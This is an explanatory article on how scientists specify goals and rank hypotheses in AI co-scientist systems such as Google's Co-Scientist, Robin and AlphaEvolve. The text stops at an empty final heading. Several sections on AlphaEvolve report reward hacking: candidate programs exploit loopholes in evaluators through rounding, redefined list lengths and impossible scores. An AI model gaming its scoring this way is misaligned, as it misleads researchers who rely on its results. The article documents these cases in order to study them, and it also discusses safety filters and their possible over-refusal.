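# How scientists specify goals and rank hypotheses in AI co-scientist systems

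## What AI co-scientist systems are and where a researcher acts on them

An AI co-scientist system is software in which several language-model agents propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses for a goal that a human researcher sets. The best-known example is Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025. Others are Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Kosmos, from Edison Scientific. Biologists have used such systems to look for new uses for old drugs, and computer scientists have used them to test changes to machine-learning programs. The systems have no settled name, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists "AI scientists", "co-scientists", "hypothesis machines" and "virtual scientific collaborators" as labels for much the same thing.

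A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise papers and write code. An agent is a language model given a role, instructions and tools, such as web search or a protein database. The surrounding software calls it repeatedly to do one part of a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work to one another. These agents can share the same underlying model. All of Co-Scientist's agents run on Google's Gemini, and the critic differs from the proposer mainly in its instructions and tools.

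A hypothesis is a proposed answer that an experiment could show to be wrong, such as that a particular drug kills certain cancer cells at a dose a patient could take. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on one question after training. A chatbot usually takes seconds to answer a question, while a run of Google's tool, from goal to final report, can take several hours. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of that computation goes into checking hypotheses rather than generating them.

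### The common cycle

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Co-Scientist system and one of its laboratory trials, on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. The trial shows the usual order of events.

A researcher starts by typing in a goal, in this case finding approved drugs that might also work against the leukaemia. A Supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and assigns them. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and the Reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal referee would. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that variants of one idea don't crowd out other ideas.

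The Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with a win and falls with a loss. The Evolution agent combines and rewrites the top-rated hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament. Meanwhile, the Meta-review agent collects findings from the debates, passes them back to the other agents, and eventually writes the report.

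In the version that Google offers to individual scientists, the researcher receives a report that orders proposals by Elo rating and also sorts them into two bins, "High Potential" and "Non-Viable", according to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*. This ranking happens before any laboratory testing. For the leukaemia work, expert scientists chose which candidates to test in the laboratory and then tested them on cell lines. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the software ran none of those experiments.

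Robin extends the cycle by feeding laboratory results back into it. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed a mechanism to target and a set of molecules, the staff tested ten of them, and Robin analysed the data and used its analysis to propose a second set. This second round was based on measurements, whereas Co-Scientist's revisions in the leaderboard stage rest on argument and literature. Such closed loops are still uncommon, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the evidence for them "still often anecdotal".

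Zitnik also explains why ranking matters much more in biology than in some other fields. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so a system can produce huge numbers of candidates and keep those that pass. A biological test is slow and expensive, and even a clean result settles only part of the question. A laboratory that can afford ten tests must choose which ten to run, and the software's ranking is a suggestion for that choice.

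### The main systems and who can use them

- August 2024: the AI Scientist. Sakana AI's first version, set out in *The AI Scientist* (2024), covers machine-learning research, where the experiments are themselves programs and no laboratory is necessary. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, which Ying (2026), in *The AI scientist arrives*, counts among three landmark papers of the year. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describes two ways of running it, one from a code template that a person supplies and one without. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop with a 70 percent acceptance rate. A successor came out in October 2026 with open code, so anyone with the skill and the computing budget can run it. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, offer it both as a co-scientist tool and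 as a fully autonomous researcher.

- February 2025: Co-Scientist. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, announced it, and *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026. On the same day Google said it would open the system to individual researchers under the name Hypothesis Generation. In late August 2026 the way in was still an interest form, with no guarantee of access, and a user who got in could have three standard runs and one longer "advanced" run going at a time. Organisations have a separate route through Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses.

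- May 2025: Robin. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, introduced a workflow of three agents, Crow and Falcon for the literature and Finch for data analysis. *Nature* published the paper alongside Co-Scientist's in May 2026. The code is open, and FutureHouse has put example runs next to it.

- November 2025: Kosmos. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released it as a commercial service. A researcher gives Kosmos a dataset along with a written objective.

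Business access to Co-Scientist has been widening. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias's *Gemini for Science* named the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories as users in a private preview. By July, the release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced that a simpler Idea Generation agent was being removed and directed users who wanted hypotheses to Co-Scientist or Google's Deep Research tool. Access for individuals may change again, since Google's *Gemini for Science* says that Google Labs is combining its early science experiments in one shared workbench.

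The systems in the two *Nature* papers ran on models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers. Newer models have probably improved the hypotheses, but they don't by themselves change where a researcher can intervene in the workflow, because that depends on how engineers built the software around the model.

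Schmidgall and colleagues also connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that deposits thin layers of material from hot gas (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, August 2026). Co-Scientist designed a way to make MXenes, a family of very thin metal compounds, and the reactor produced a layered material that shared key structural features with them.

### Four points at which a person can act

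A researcher can influence an AI co-scientist system by stating the goal, setting the criteria, giving feedback during a run, and choosing what to test.

The researcher states the goal before the run starts. In Hypothesis Generation, an agent interviews the researcher until it has a research challenge, some focus areas and a set of preferences. Other systems take data or a program instead. The goal limits which hypotheses can come up. A request for approved drugs against leukaemia is unlikely to produce a new way of transplanting bone marrow, however good the idea. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to keep framing the problems even as software takes over large-scale exploration and execution.

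Criteria are the qualities the system uses to compare hypotheses. Two laboratories with the same goal can want different hypotheses, since one may prefer an idea that is likely to work and the other an idea nobody has tried. Co-Scientist's default criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, and the researcher can add attributes and constraints. For example, a group with no animal facility could ask for hypotheses it can test in cells. A researcher who adds nothing relies on Google's judgement of what makes a hypothesis good.

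Gottweis and colleagues write that during a run, scientists can add their own hypotheses, refine the system's, or comment in an ordinary chat. Comments made in the first hour can redirect the rest of the run, but comments on the finished report can only lead to another run. Google's manual for Hypothesis Generation describes an interview before the run, an email when the report is ready, and an agent that scientists can question about the report.

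In the last step, the researcher chooses which hypotheses to test. They have the final say, but they see fewer options than at any earlier stage because they usually read only a shortlist of the top-ranked hypotheses. The ranking therefore rules out most hypotheses before the researcher chooses, and a good idea ranked two-hundredth is in practice lost, even though it is still available.

### Steering, approval and labour

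A researcher can act at all four points without affecting which hypotheses the laboratory tests. Their input counts as steering only if different input would have led the laboratory to test different hypotheses.

The amount of work a researcher does is a poor guide to how much they influence the result. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of people and agents, describes a complexity theorist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs over eight turns of conversation. The theorist typed only a small share of the text, but pointed out missing prior work and corrected a false assumption in one lemma that the write-up would otherwise have relied on. *Position* calls such moments "key steering points". This case involves a proof and no experiment, but the same reasoning applies to experimental work.

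Approval means saying yes to what would have happened anyway. Suppose a laboratory always orders the three top-ranked drugs and a senior scientist signs the order form. The laboratory would order the same drugs without the signature. A scientist who could have struck a drug off the list but chose not to had a means of steering, because a different answer would have changed the experiment. An observer can't tell from a single yes whether the scientist had a real veto. That requires a record of refusals, or at least a comparison between the software's list and the experiments the laboratory went on to do.

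Ordinary usage logs won't provide that record. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* describes a log entry for each completed run, with the name of the person who started it, the duration and the amount of text processed. An administrator can use these entries to charge the right department, but can't tell from them whether the person altered the outcome.

Labour is the physical work of the experiment, and Robin is the clearest case of labour being separate from steering. Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses, while "human researchers executed the physical experiments". People did choose the disease, which matters a good deal under the counterfactual test because Robin would have proposed other drugs for another disease.

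Machines can also take over the labour. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that joins language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. The system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human intervention. Here the researcher does less of both the steering and the labour, although a researcher could hand all the pipetting to a robot and still pick every experiment.

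According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say that a scientist would always be in the loop, but that phrase could describe someone who picks the experiments, someone who signs the form or someone who fills the wells of a plate. Responsibility is separate from these roles. Google DeepMind tells users that they are responsible for any decision they make with Co-Scientist's output, and this applies even to a user who accepts the top suggestion without further thought.

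The counterfactual test has two limitations. First, it measures whether a person made a difference, not whether they got what they wanted. A clumsily worded goal can change the hypotheses a great deal in a direction nobody intended. Second, language models usually have some randomness, so the same goal entered twice can produce two different lists. If a researcher rewords a goal and new hypotheses appear, the rewording may not be the cause. To find out, someone has to run each wording several times and check whether the lists differ more between wordings than within one.

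## Research goals written in ordinary language

A researcher writes a goal for Co-Scientist in ordinary sentences. A 2025 feature in *Nature* on teams of AI agents describes the usual input as a few sentences that give a goal and the format for the answer. In part of the leukaemia work, for example, the format was the "specific aims" page that opens a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health. According to Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist accepts anything from a single statement to documents of tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). A researcher can also attach hundreds of earlier publications as PDFs.

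The written goal has to include most of what the researcher wants to decide in advance. A system from Stanford University lets users give each agent a scientific speciality, so an immunologist agent can argue with a computational biologist agent. Co-Scientist's users can't do this, as *Nature* points out. Someone who wants an immunologist's view has to ask for it in the goal.

### From prose to a plan configuration

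Before its agents draft anything, Co-Scientist turns the goal into a plan configuration, a short summary with three parts. Preferences describe what the answer should focus on, attributes are qualities the software will use to compare hypotheses, and constraints are conditions every hypothesis should meet.

The supplement to the paper by Gottweis and colleagues includes a worked example about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. The request concerns nucleoporins, the proteins that make up the pores through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. It also mentions phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, which can change how the protein behaves.

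A researcher asks Co-Scientist for a new hypothesis about a key factor or process that causes ALS and involves phosphorylation of a nucleoporin. They also ask for a detailed explanation of the mechanism and a feasible experiment to test it. The system reduces the request to a preference for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism, the attributes "Novelty, Feasibility", and the constraints "should be correct, should be novel".

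| In the researcher's request | In the plan configuration |
|---|---|
| A cause of ALS | Absent |
| Phosphorylation of a nucleoporin | Absent |
| A new hypothesis | In the preferences, the attributes and the constraints |
| A detailed mechanism | In the preferences |
| A feasible experiment | Only as the attribute "Feasibility" |
| No mention of correctness | The constraint "should be correct" |

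The summary omits the subject of the request, so anyone who saw only the plan configuration couldn't tell whether the researcher worked on ALS or solar cells. It states the novelty requirement three times and adds a requirement that the hypothesis be correct, which no agent can really enforce because the experiment is meant to test that. In practice, an agent can check only that a hypothesis doesn't contradict the literature, and that check may count against the novelty the researcher asked for.

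Losing the subject does little harm, because the plan configuration doesn't replace the original text. The supplement also contains templates for the prompts, the instructions that the language model receives each time the software calls it. The template for drafting a hypothesis from the literature has blanks for the goal, the preferences (labelled as the criteria for a strong hypothesis) and the articles the agent has found. The templates for debating, comparing and improving hypotheses, and for summarising their reviews, also include the goal and the preferences. One of the Reflection agent's templates omits both, because it is used only to check whether a given hypothesis could explain the observations in a given article.

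In the ALS case, the Generation agent receives the researcher's own wording about nucleoporins, and so does the Ranking agent when it compares two hypotheses. A proposal about the wrong disease should therefore lose to one about ALS, even though the plan configuration never mentions ALS.

The plan configuration still matters because it defines what the agents count as good. The comparison template has an agent judge which of two hypotheses is superior on the listed attributes, here novelty and feasibility. The researcher asked for an experiment that a laboratory could carry out, but the attribute is the single word "Feasibility", which could equally mean that the experiment is cheap, that the mechanism is plausible, or that a treatment based on it would be practical. The full request is in the same prompt and may resolve the ambiguity, but it appears as background, while the attribute is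 part of the instruction.

Changing the wording of a goal can therefore affect the hypotheses in two ways. If a researcher adds that the laboratory works only with cells, the prompts include that sentence as part of the goal, and the software may also turn it into a constraint. If the software leaves out the constraint, the agents can still read it in the goal. This duplication helps less when the software adds a criterion the researcher didn't intend. For example, a researcher might mention in passing that earlier groups used mice, and the software might record a preference for mouse experiments. The agents would then see that preference repeatedly during the run, each time labelled as one of the researcher's own criteria.

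### How much a goal should say

A single prompt can specify both the research area and the experimental method. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford University School of Medicine, used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Peltz explained in PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the team gave Co-Scientist one carefully prepared prompt and used the one response that came back. The prompt specified the area as epigenomic effects, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. It also specified the experimental method, which used the team's own hepatic organoids, small clumps of liver tissue that the laboratory grows from human cells.

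Peltz's team had therefore chosen the area of biology and the testing method before Co-Scientist produced any output. The software only had to propose which epigenomic targets to pursue. By the counterfactual test, this is probably strong steering, although the team typed one prompt and then waited. If the team had asked simply for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the list might have included anti-inflammatory or antiviral drugs, and organoids might have been the wrong way to test them.

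Peltz doesn't recommend the single prompt as a general method, and told PsyPost that in most cases it is important to go back and forth with an AI to define the question better.

A researcher can also do much of the summarising for the software. To evaluate Co-Scientist, Gottweis and colleagues had specialists write 15 research goals in a fuller format, with a title, the goals, preferences, the attributes of a good solution and experimental constraints. Here the researcher who wrote the ALS request could have listed the nucleoporins under goals and the detailed mechanism under preferences. They could also have defined "feasibility" themselves, by asking under solution attributes for an effect that can be observed in nerve cells grown from patients and by ruling out work on animals under experimental constraints.

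The headings also require people to decide things they might have left vague. A specialist who sees an empty space for experimental constraints has to think about what the laboratory can do, and may change the research question as a result. Most people who type a few sentences into a box will not make this effort. The results on the 15 goals describe how Co-Scientist performs for experts who have written a careful brief, so they may overstate how well it performs for casual users.

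Software can also ask the researcher for a fuller brief. At least one current system, Google's Hypothesis Generation, does this in an opening interview that covers much the same topics as the first three headings of the expert format. The interview lets a researcher who wrote "feasible" explain what they meant while it is still easy to do so.

An agent that helps researchers write their goals can also choose much of the content. If a researcher arrives with a vague interest in ALS and agrees to whatever focus areas the agent suggests, the resulting goal is detailed, but most of the detail came from the software and the researcher only approved it.

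Clarifying questions also arise inside Co-Scientist, in one of its methods for generating hypotheses, where the language model plays several experts who debate the goal. The prompt template includes an instruction to ask questions wherever something is ambiguous, and the experts ask one another. If it is unclear whether "feasible" in the goal refers to cost, one simulated expert can ask and another can answer, and the run continues with an interpretation that the scientist never saw.

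### Robin starts from a disease

Robin needs much less input from its user. In the workflow Rodriques and colleagues introduced, the research goal is the name of a disease. The open-source code has other settings, such as how many laboratory tests and drugs Robin should propose, but these control only the size of the search.

Robin then sets its own goal. It writes questions about how the disease arises, and its agent Crow searches the literature for answers. Robin uses these to propose possible mechanisms, each with an assay, a laboratory test that would show whether a drug affects the mechanism. Crow writes a report on each proposal, and a language model, called an LLM judge, compares the reports in pairs and picks the better proposal from each pair. The winning mechanism and assay become the goal for the next stage, in which Robin looks for drugs.

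For dry age-related macular degeneration, Robin chose to focus on the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. The eye's light-sensing cells constantly shed worn-out fragments, which the cells in this layer swallow and digest in a process called phagocytosis. Robin's plan was to find drugs that increase phagocytosis and to measure their effect on cells in a dish.

That choice probably did more than any later step to determine which drugs the laboratory tested. A drug that protects the retina in some other way can't score well in an assay that measures phagocytosis. The first drugs that US regulators approved for the advanced form of dry macular degeneration block the complement system, which is part of the immune system. A specialist setting the sub-goal could reasonably have started there, and the list of candidates would have been quite different.

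In the liver fibrosis work, Peltz's team supplied the disease, the area of biology and the experimental system, whereas Robin's users supplied only the disease and the software supplied the rest. FutureHouse's staff could have refused to run the assay, but refusing a plan gives less influence than writing one, because whoever refuses has to wait for the software to propose another.

The better arrangement depends on the group using the system. A laboratory that has spent years perfecting its organoids has no use for a plan that requires a different assay. A group that is new to a disease may well have no view on the mechanism, so a literature search over many possibilities serves it better than the first idea that comes to mind. Because Robin's code is open, a group with a firm view can write its own goal for the drug stage and skip the software's choice of assay.

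### A question from people who knew the answer

The best-known test of a written goal concerns antimicrobial resistance, and the scientists who wrote the goal already had the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Phages have their own parasites, called phage satellites, which are small stretches of DNA that hijack a phage's machinery to spread.

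One family of satellites is called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance and occur in more than 200 species of bacteria. They build their own heads but have no tails, which they need to infect bacteria. Their wide distribution was puzzling, especially because a phage tail generally fits only certain bacteria.

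Penadés and Costa's group found by experiment how cf-PICIs spread between bacterial species. The microbiology newsletter post *Ay ay ay AI* explains that cf-PICIs release heads without tails, which then attach to phage tails released by other cells, including cells of other species. With a new tail, a head can enter a new kind of bacterium. The group had submitted a manuscript on this when they tried Co-Scientist in 2024, but it wasn't public.

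Penadés, Costa and their colleagues asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Within two days, it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which widens their host range. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés was stunned. He first suspected that someone had got into his computer, and emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system had not seen his files. In Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Costa calls the main hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken the group several years to reach.

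Accounts of the test differ on how much help Co-Scientist had. Gottweis and colleagues write that it had "only minimal background information" and reached the hypothesis independently. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with Penadés and Costa, goes further and says it proposed the idea "entirely on its own". According to Horizons, the input consisted of the research question, an introduction and a list of references.

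The material included the group's 2023 paper, whose title already describes a family of genetic elements that "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Co-Scientist therefore didn't have to discover that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages. The 2023 paper didn't identify the source of the tails that let cf-PICIs cross between species. At the time, the group believed a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later learned that it can also pick up tails outside the cell.

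Penadés has conceded much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said in an interview, and he credited the system with putting the bits together. He also said, as quoted in *Ay ay ay AI*, that all four lower-ranked hypotheses made sense, and that one was an idea the group had never considered and has since begun to work on. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

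The second reply is stronger because the group couldn't have hinted at an idea they had never had, though they could have unintentionally hinted at the first hypothesis. An idea that is new to the group may still be wrong, however, and the match with unpublished experiments, which made the test famous, applies only to the top-ranked hypothesis.

The published facts don't suggest that anyone rigged the question. It is the obvious one to ask about cf-PICIs, it doesn't mention tails, and Co-Scientist gave five different answers to it, so the wording didn't force the right one. The bigger problem is what the group could leave out of the introduction. Before their experiments, they believed that the tails had to come from the same cell. Had they written the goal then, they might well have stated that belief as fact in the introduction, and the agents would have seen it throughout the run. By 2024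 the group knew the belief was false, so even a fair introduction could omit the mistake that had kept them from finding the answer.

Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it didn't pick up the same-cell limitation from the literature, and so could combine facts that the group had kept apart. If so, a scientist who is stuck may do better with a shorter goal, because the background they would naturally supply includes whatever is keeping them stuck. But in the liver fibrosis work, careful detail in the prompt seems to have helped, and a single case isn't enough to show which situation is more common.

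Nobody could have written this goal, or given Co-Scientist these references, in 2015, when the group began exploring how these elements work. Imperial College London dates the discovery of cf-PICIs to 2023, and the goal relied on the paper from that year. According to PsyPost's headline, the mystery took humans a decade, and Google DeepMind writes that having the hypothesis earlier would have saved the team years. But the two-day run could have replaced only the reasoning between the 2023 paper and the right idea about where the tails come from. That might still have spared the group some wrong turns, though they would have had to do the experiments anyway.

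The hypothesis was also less detailed than the finding. The *Cell* paper by Gottweis, Penades and colleagues describes the test as one of "high-level hypotheses", and at that level the match is close. The experiments also showed that cf-PICIs use particular adaptor and connector proteins to join their heads to the tails of other phages. In a fairer test of goal-writing, scientists would write the goal before anyone knew the answer and run the experiments afterwards. The leukaemia and liver fibrosis studies followed that order, so they are better evidence on this point, though their results are less striking.

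### Goals that the developer blocks

Google's Co-Scientist checks a research goal for safety when the researcher enters it, and rejects the goal if it appears dangerous. Since a harmless goal can still lead to a dangerous idea, the software also checks the hypotheses, keeping unsafe ones out of the tournament and hiding them from the user. The Meta-review agent's overview of the research directions provides another way to detect that a run is moving in an unsafe direction.

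Gottweis and colleagues tested the first of these checks with 1,200 adversarial research goals, which ask for something harmful, on 40 topics. Co-Scientist rejected them all in this preliminary test. According to Google DeepMind, the system also went through internal and external safety evaluations before it opened to individual researchers in 2026, and separate independent evaluations examined whether people could misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The findings led the company to build custom safety classifiers, programs that flag unethical goals and reduce the chance that unsafe information reaches the user. This suggests that the preliminary test was not enough to establish that the system was safe.

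If Co-Scientist rejects a research goal, the researcher can see that nothing has happened and can reword the goal or ask Google why. But if it withholds a hypothesis, the report doesn't show that anything is missing. The researcher chooses from the remaining hypotheses and can't object to how Google's rules have changed which experiments are possible.

Legitimate research goals often resemble harmful ones. The cf-PICI question is about how genes for antibiotic resistance move between species, and a good answer could help people stop that movement or cause it. A test of only harmful goals can't measure how often the filter would reject a microbiologist's question like this one. To find that out, Google would also need to test the system on legitimate goals about dangerous organisms and count how many it refused.

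## Goals given as code, scores or data

When a researcher writes a goal in prose, the software must determine what counts as a good answer. Other systems take code or data, which can define a good answer much more precisely or leave it undefined. The table lists these inputs in order, starting with the one that defines success most precisely.

| Input | Example | What the user settles | What the software chooses |
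|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator, a program that scores each candidate | AlphaEvolve | The exact measure of success | How to raise the score |
| A code template | The first AI Scientist | The experimental set-up and some starting ideas | Which changes to try and which results matter |
| A topic | The later AI Scientist | The field | The idea, the code and the comparison |
| An objective and a dataset | Kosmos | A broad question and the evidence | The smaller questions, the analyses and when to stop |
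| A dataset alone | AutoDiscovery | The evidence | The question |

### A program that scores each candidate

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into a "What?" that the human defines and a "How?" that the system figures out. The "What?" is mainly an evaluator, a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The user also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that the software may rewrite. This program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same value. The user can add a prose description as background, but Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers not to use the product if they have only a description or code that doesn't work.

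The software then repeats a cycle. It takes a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes edits, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the software saves it in the database with its score. Programs with good scores become the starting points for later edits. Bad suggestions do little harm because they score badly and are discarded.

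Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One is to find the most points that can be marked on a square grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. The record for the 64 × 64 grid was 110 points. The mathematicians who set it suspected that 112 was possible, because doubling the side of a small grid often doubles the best count, as it does from 28 on the 16 × 16 grid to 56 on the 32 × 32 grid. They searched for many months without finding such a set.

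An evaluator for this problem only has to check the marked points for isosceles triangles and, if it finds none, return the number of points. Each of AlphaEvolve's programs searched for a set of points within a fixed time limit, starting from the best set so far, and was scored on the best set it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore set off a fast search through millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues also wrote in the prompt that the best sets were probably close to symmetrical in four directions, perhaps slightly off-centre, with most points near the edge. After a few days, AlphaEvolve found a valid set of 112 points.

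The evaluator determines which answers count, while written advice affects which answers the search tries and can greatly change the result. Georgiev and colleagues ran one experiment with and without a hint. The goal was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, which for every point in a finite geometry contains all the other points of some line through it. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve did not come close to the best known size. When the prompt mentioned that this size was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately came much closer and eventually reached it. The hint counts as steering under the counterfactual test, but the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, so the difference may be partly due to luck.

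AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, often in areas where they weren't experts.

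### When the score and the goal come apart

A search improves whatever the evaluator measures, so it will exploit any difference between the score and the real goal. Georgiev and colleagues document a clear case of this in a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A graph's edge density is the share of possible edges it has, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve when plotted.

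AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on the plot. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines, measured the area underneath, and gave smaller areas better scores. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on a bulge passes below the curve, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

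The resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible, and the mathematicians realised their mistake. They replaced the straight lines with a more cautious rule. From each point, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, since the true curve can't rise above either. The area under all these lines can't be smaller than the true area, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve. The mathematicians could spot the error easily because they knew the answer, but on an open problem, researchers could mistake an impossibly good score for a discovery.

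Rounding creates similar loopholes. *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) describes a search for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four others. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, where the differences between distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and report that such exploits were common. In one experiment, a program created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but this evaluator presumably relied on a length that the candidate program had defined.

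Closing the loopholes in a goal can take more work than running the search. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) studied singularities, points where a geometric shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp point. Mathematicians remove them with a step-by-step procedure, and Bérczi wanted a formula for a rank that keeps falling as the procedure goes on, which would help show that the procedure always ends. In the first few runs of the search, the formula's inputs included quantities that grow with the number of steps, so a formula could make the rank fall by tracking the step count without measuring anything useful about the shape.

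Bérczi ran about eleven experiments and revised the test cases, the inputs or the scoring between them. One formula scored perfectly on all 71 test singularities, but this showed only that it worked on those cases. Bérczi then found a counterexample to the general rule the formula suggested, extended the test set to 100 cases and searched again. He concludes that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function".

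Unlike Co-Scientist's Ranking agent, AlphaEvolve's evaluator doesn't take the prompt as input, so a requirement stated only in the prompt has no effect on the score. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues' prompt asked for a method that works on square grids of every size, but their evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for those sizes and unreliable for the rest.

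### Finding out what to ask for

Writing an evaluator requires a precise idea of success, and the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues often didn't have one at first. They typically started with short experiments, looked at the results, and changed the set-up before committing to a run of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because people work out what they want by using the system.

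One mathematician was looking for a small number of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes, that together cut every edge of a shape. The evaluator counted hyperplanes, so a set of five that missed a few edges got no credit for being close, and the score couldn't guide the search towards a solution. The mathematician suggested partial scores, but warned that a set that cuts 99 percent of the edges may look very different from one that cuts them all. Partial scores could therefore lead the search towards the wrong target. As a compromise, a member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a score that would allow uncut edges but penalise them heavily.

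The interface in this study includes an assistant that writes the starting program and the evaluator from a short description, so mathematicians who seldom write code can use AlphaEvolve. They can try out the evaluator before the full run, and another agent checks it for known loopholes. Even here, then, a goal can start as prose, which the assistant interprets and turns into an exact score. One participant deliberately kept the description brief and steered mostly through corrections, finding it easier to see what the assistant guessed and then correct it.

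### A code template or a topic

The first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist starts from a code template, a task description and a few seed ideas. The template is a working experiment that, as Clune explains, reproduces the training of a popular machine-learning algorithm. The system proposes changes, edits the code, runs the experiments one after another and writes a paper about the results.

A template limits the research to what its code can be adapted to do. If the template trains a small language model, the AI Scientist can try a different training schedule and compare the result with the original code's. It is much less likely to produce a useful study of image recognition, because the template has no images and no way to measure success on them. The advantage for the user is that new results are compared with those of code a person has already checked. The template doesn't specify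 which results would be worth having, so the AI Scientist judges that itself, partly by scoring its own ideas.

The later version can work without a template. The user names an area of machine learning, and the AI Scientist builds a collection of ideas within it, discards those too similar to published papers, and writes its own starting code. It then searches a tree of experiments where each branch is a different version of the code. The search has four stages: getting a first version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts one at a time to see which of them matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

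A topic allows many more ideas than a template does, but the user no longer controls the comparison. The software writes both the new method and the baseline it is compared with, so a mistake in the baseline can make a poor idea look good. Clune lists incorrect implementations and experimental errors among the system's common failures.

Even a short topic can affect what the system produces. The system generated the workshop submission that passed peer review from a prompt describing the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve it. The paper reported a negative result, which suited this theme. The prompt probably contributed to that, although people also filtered the system's output for fit with the workshop.

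### An open objective and a dataset

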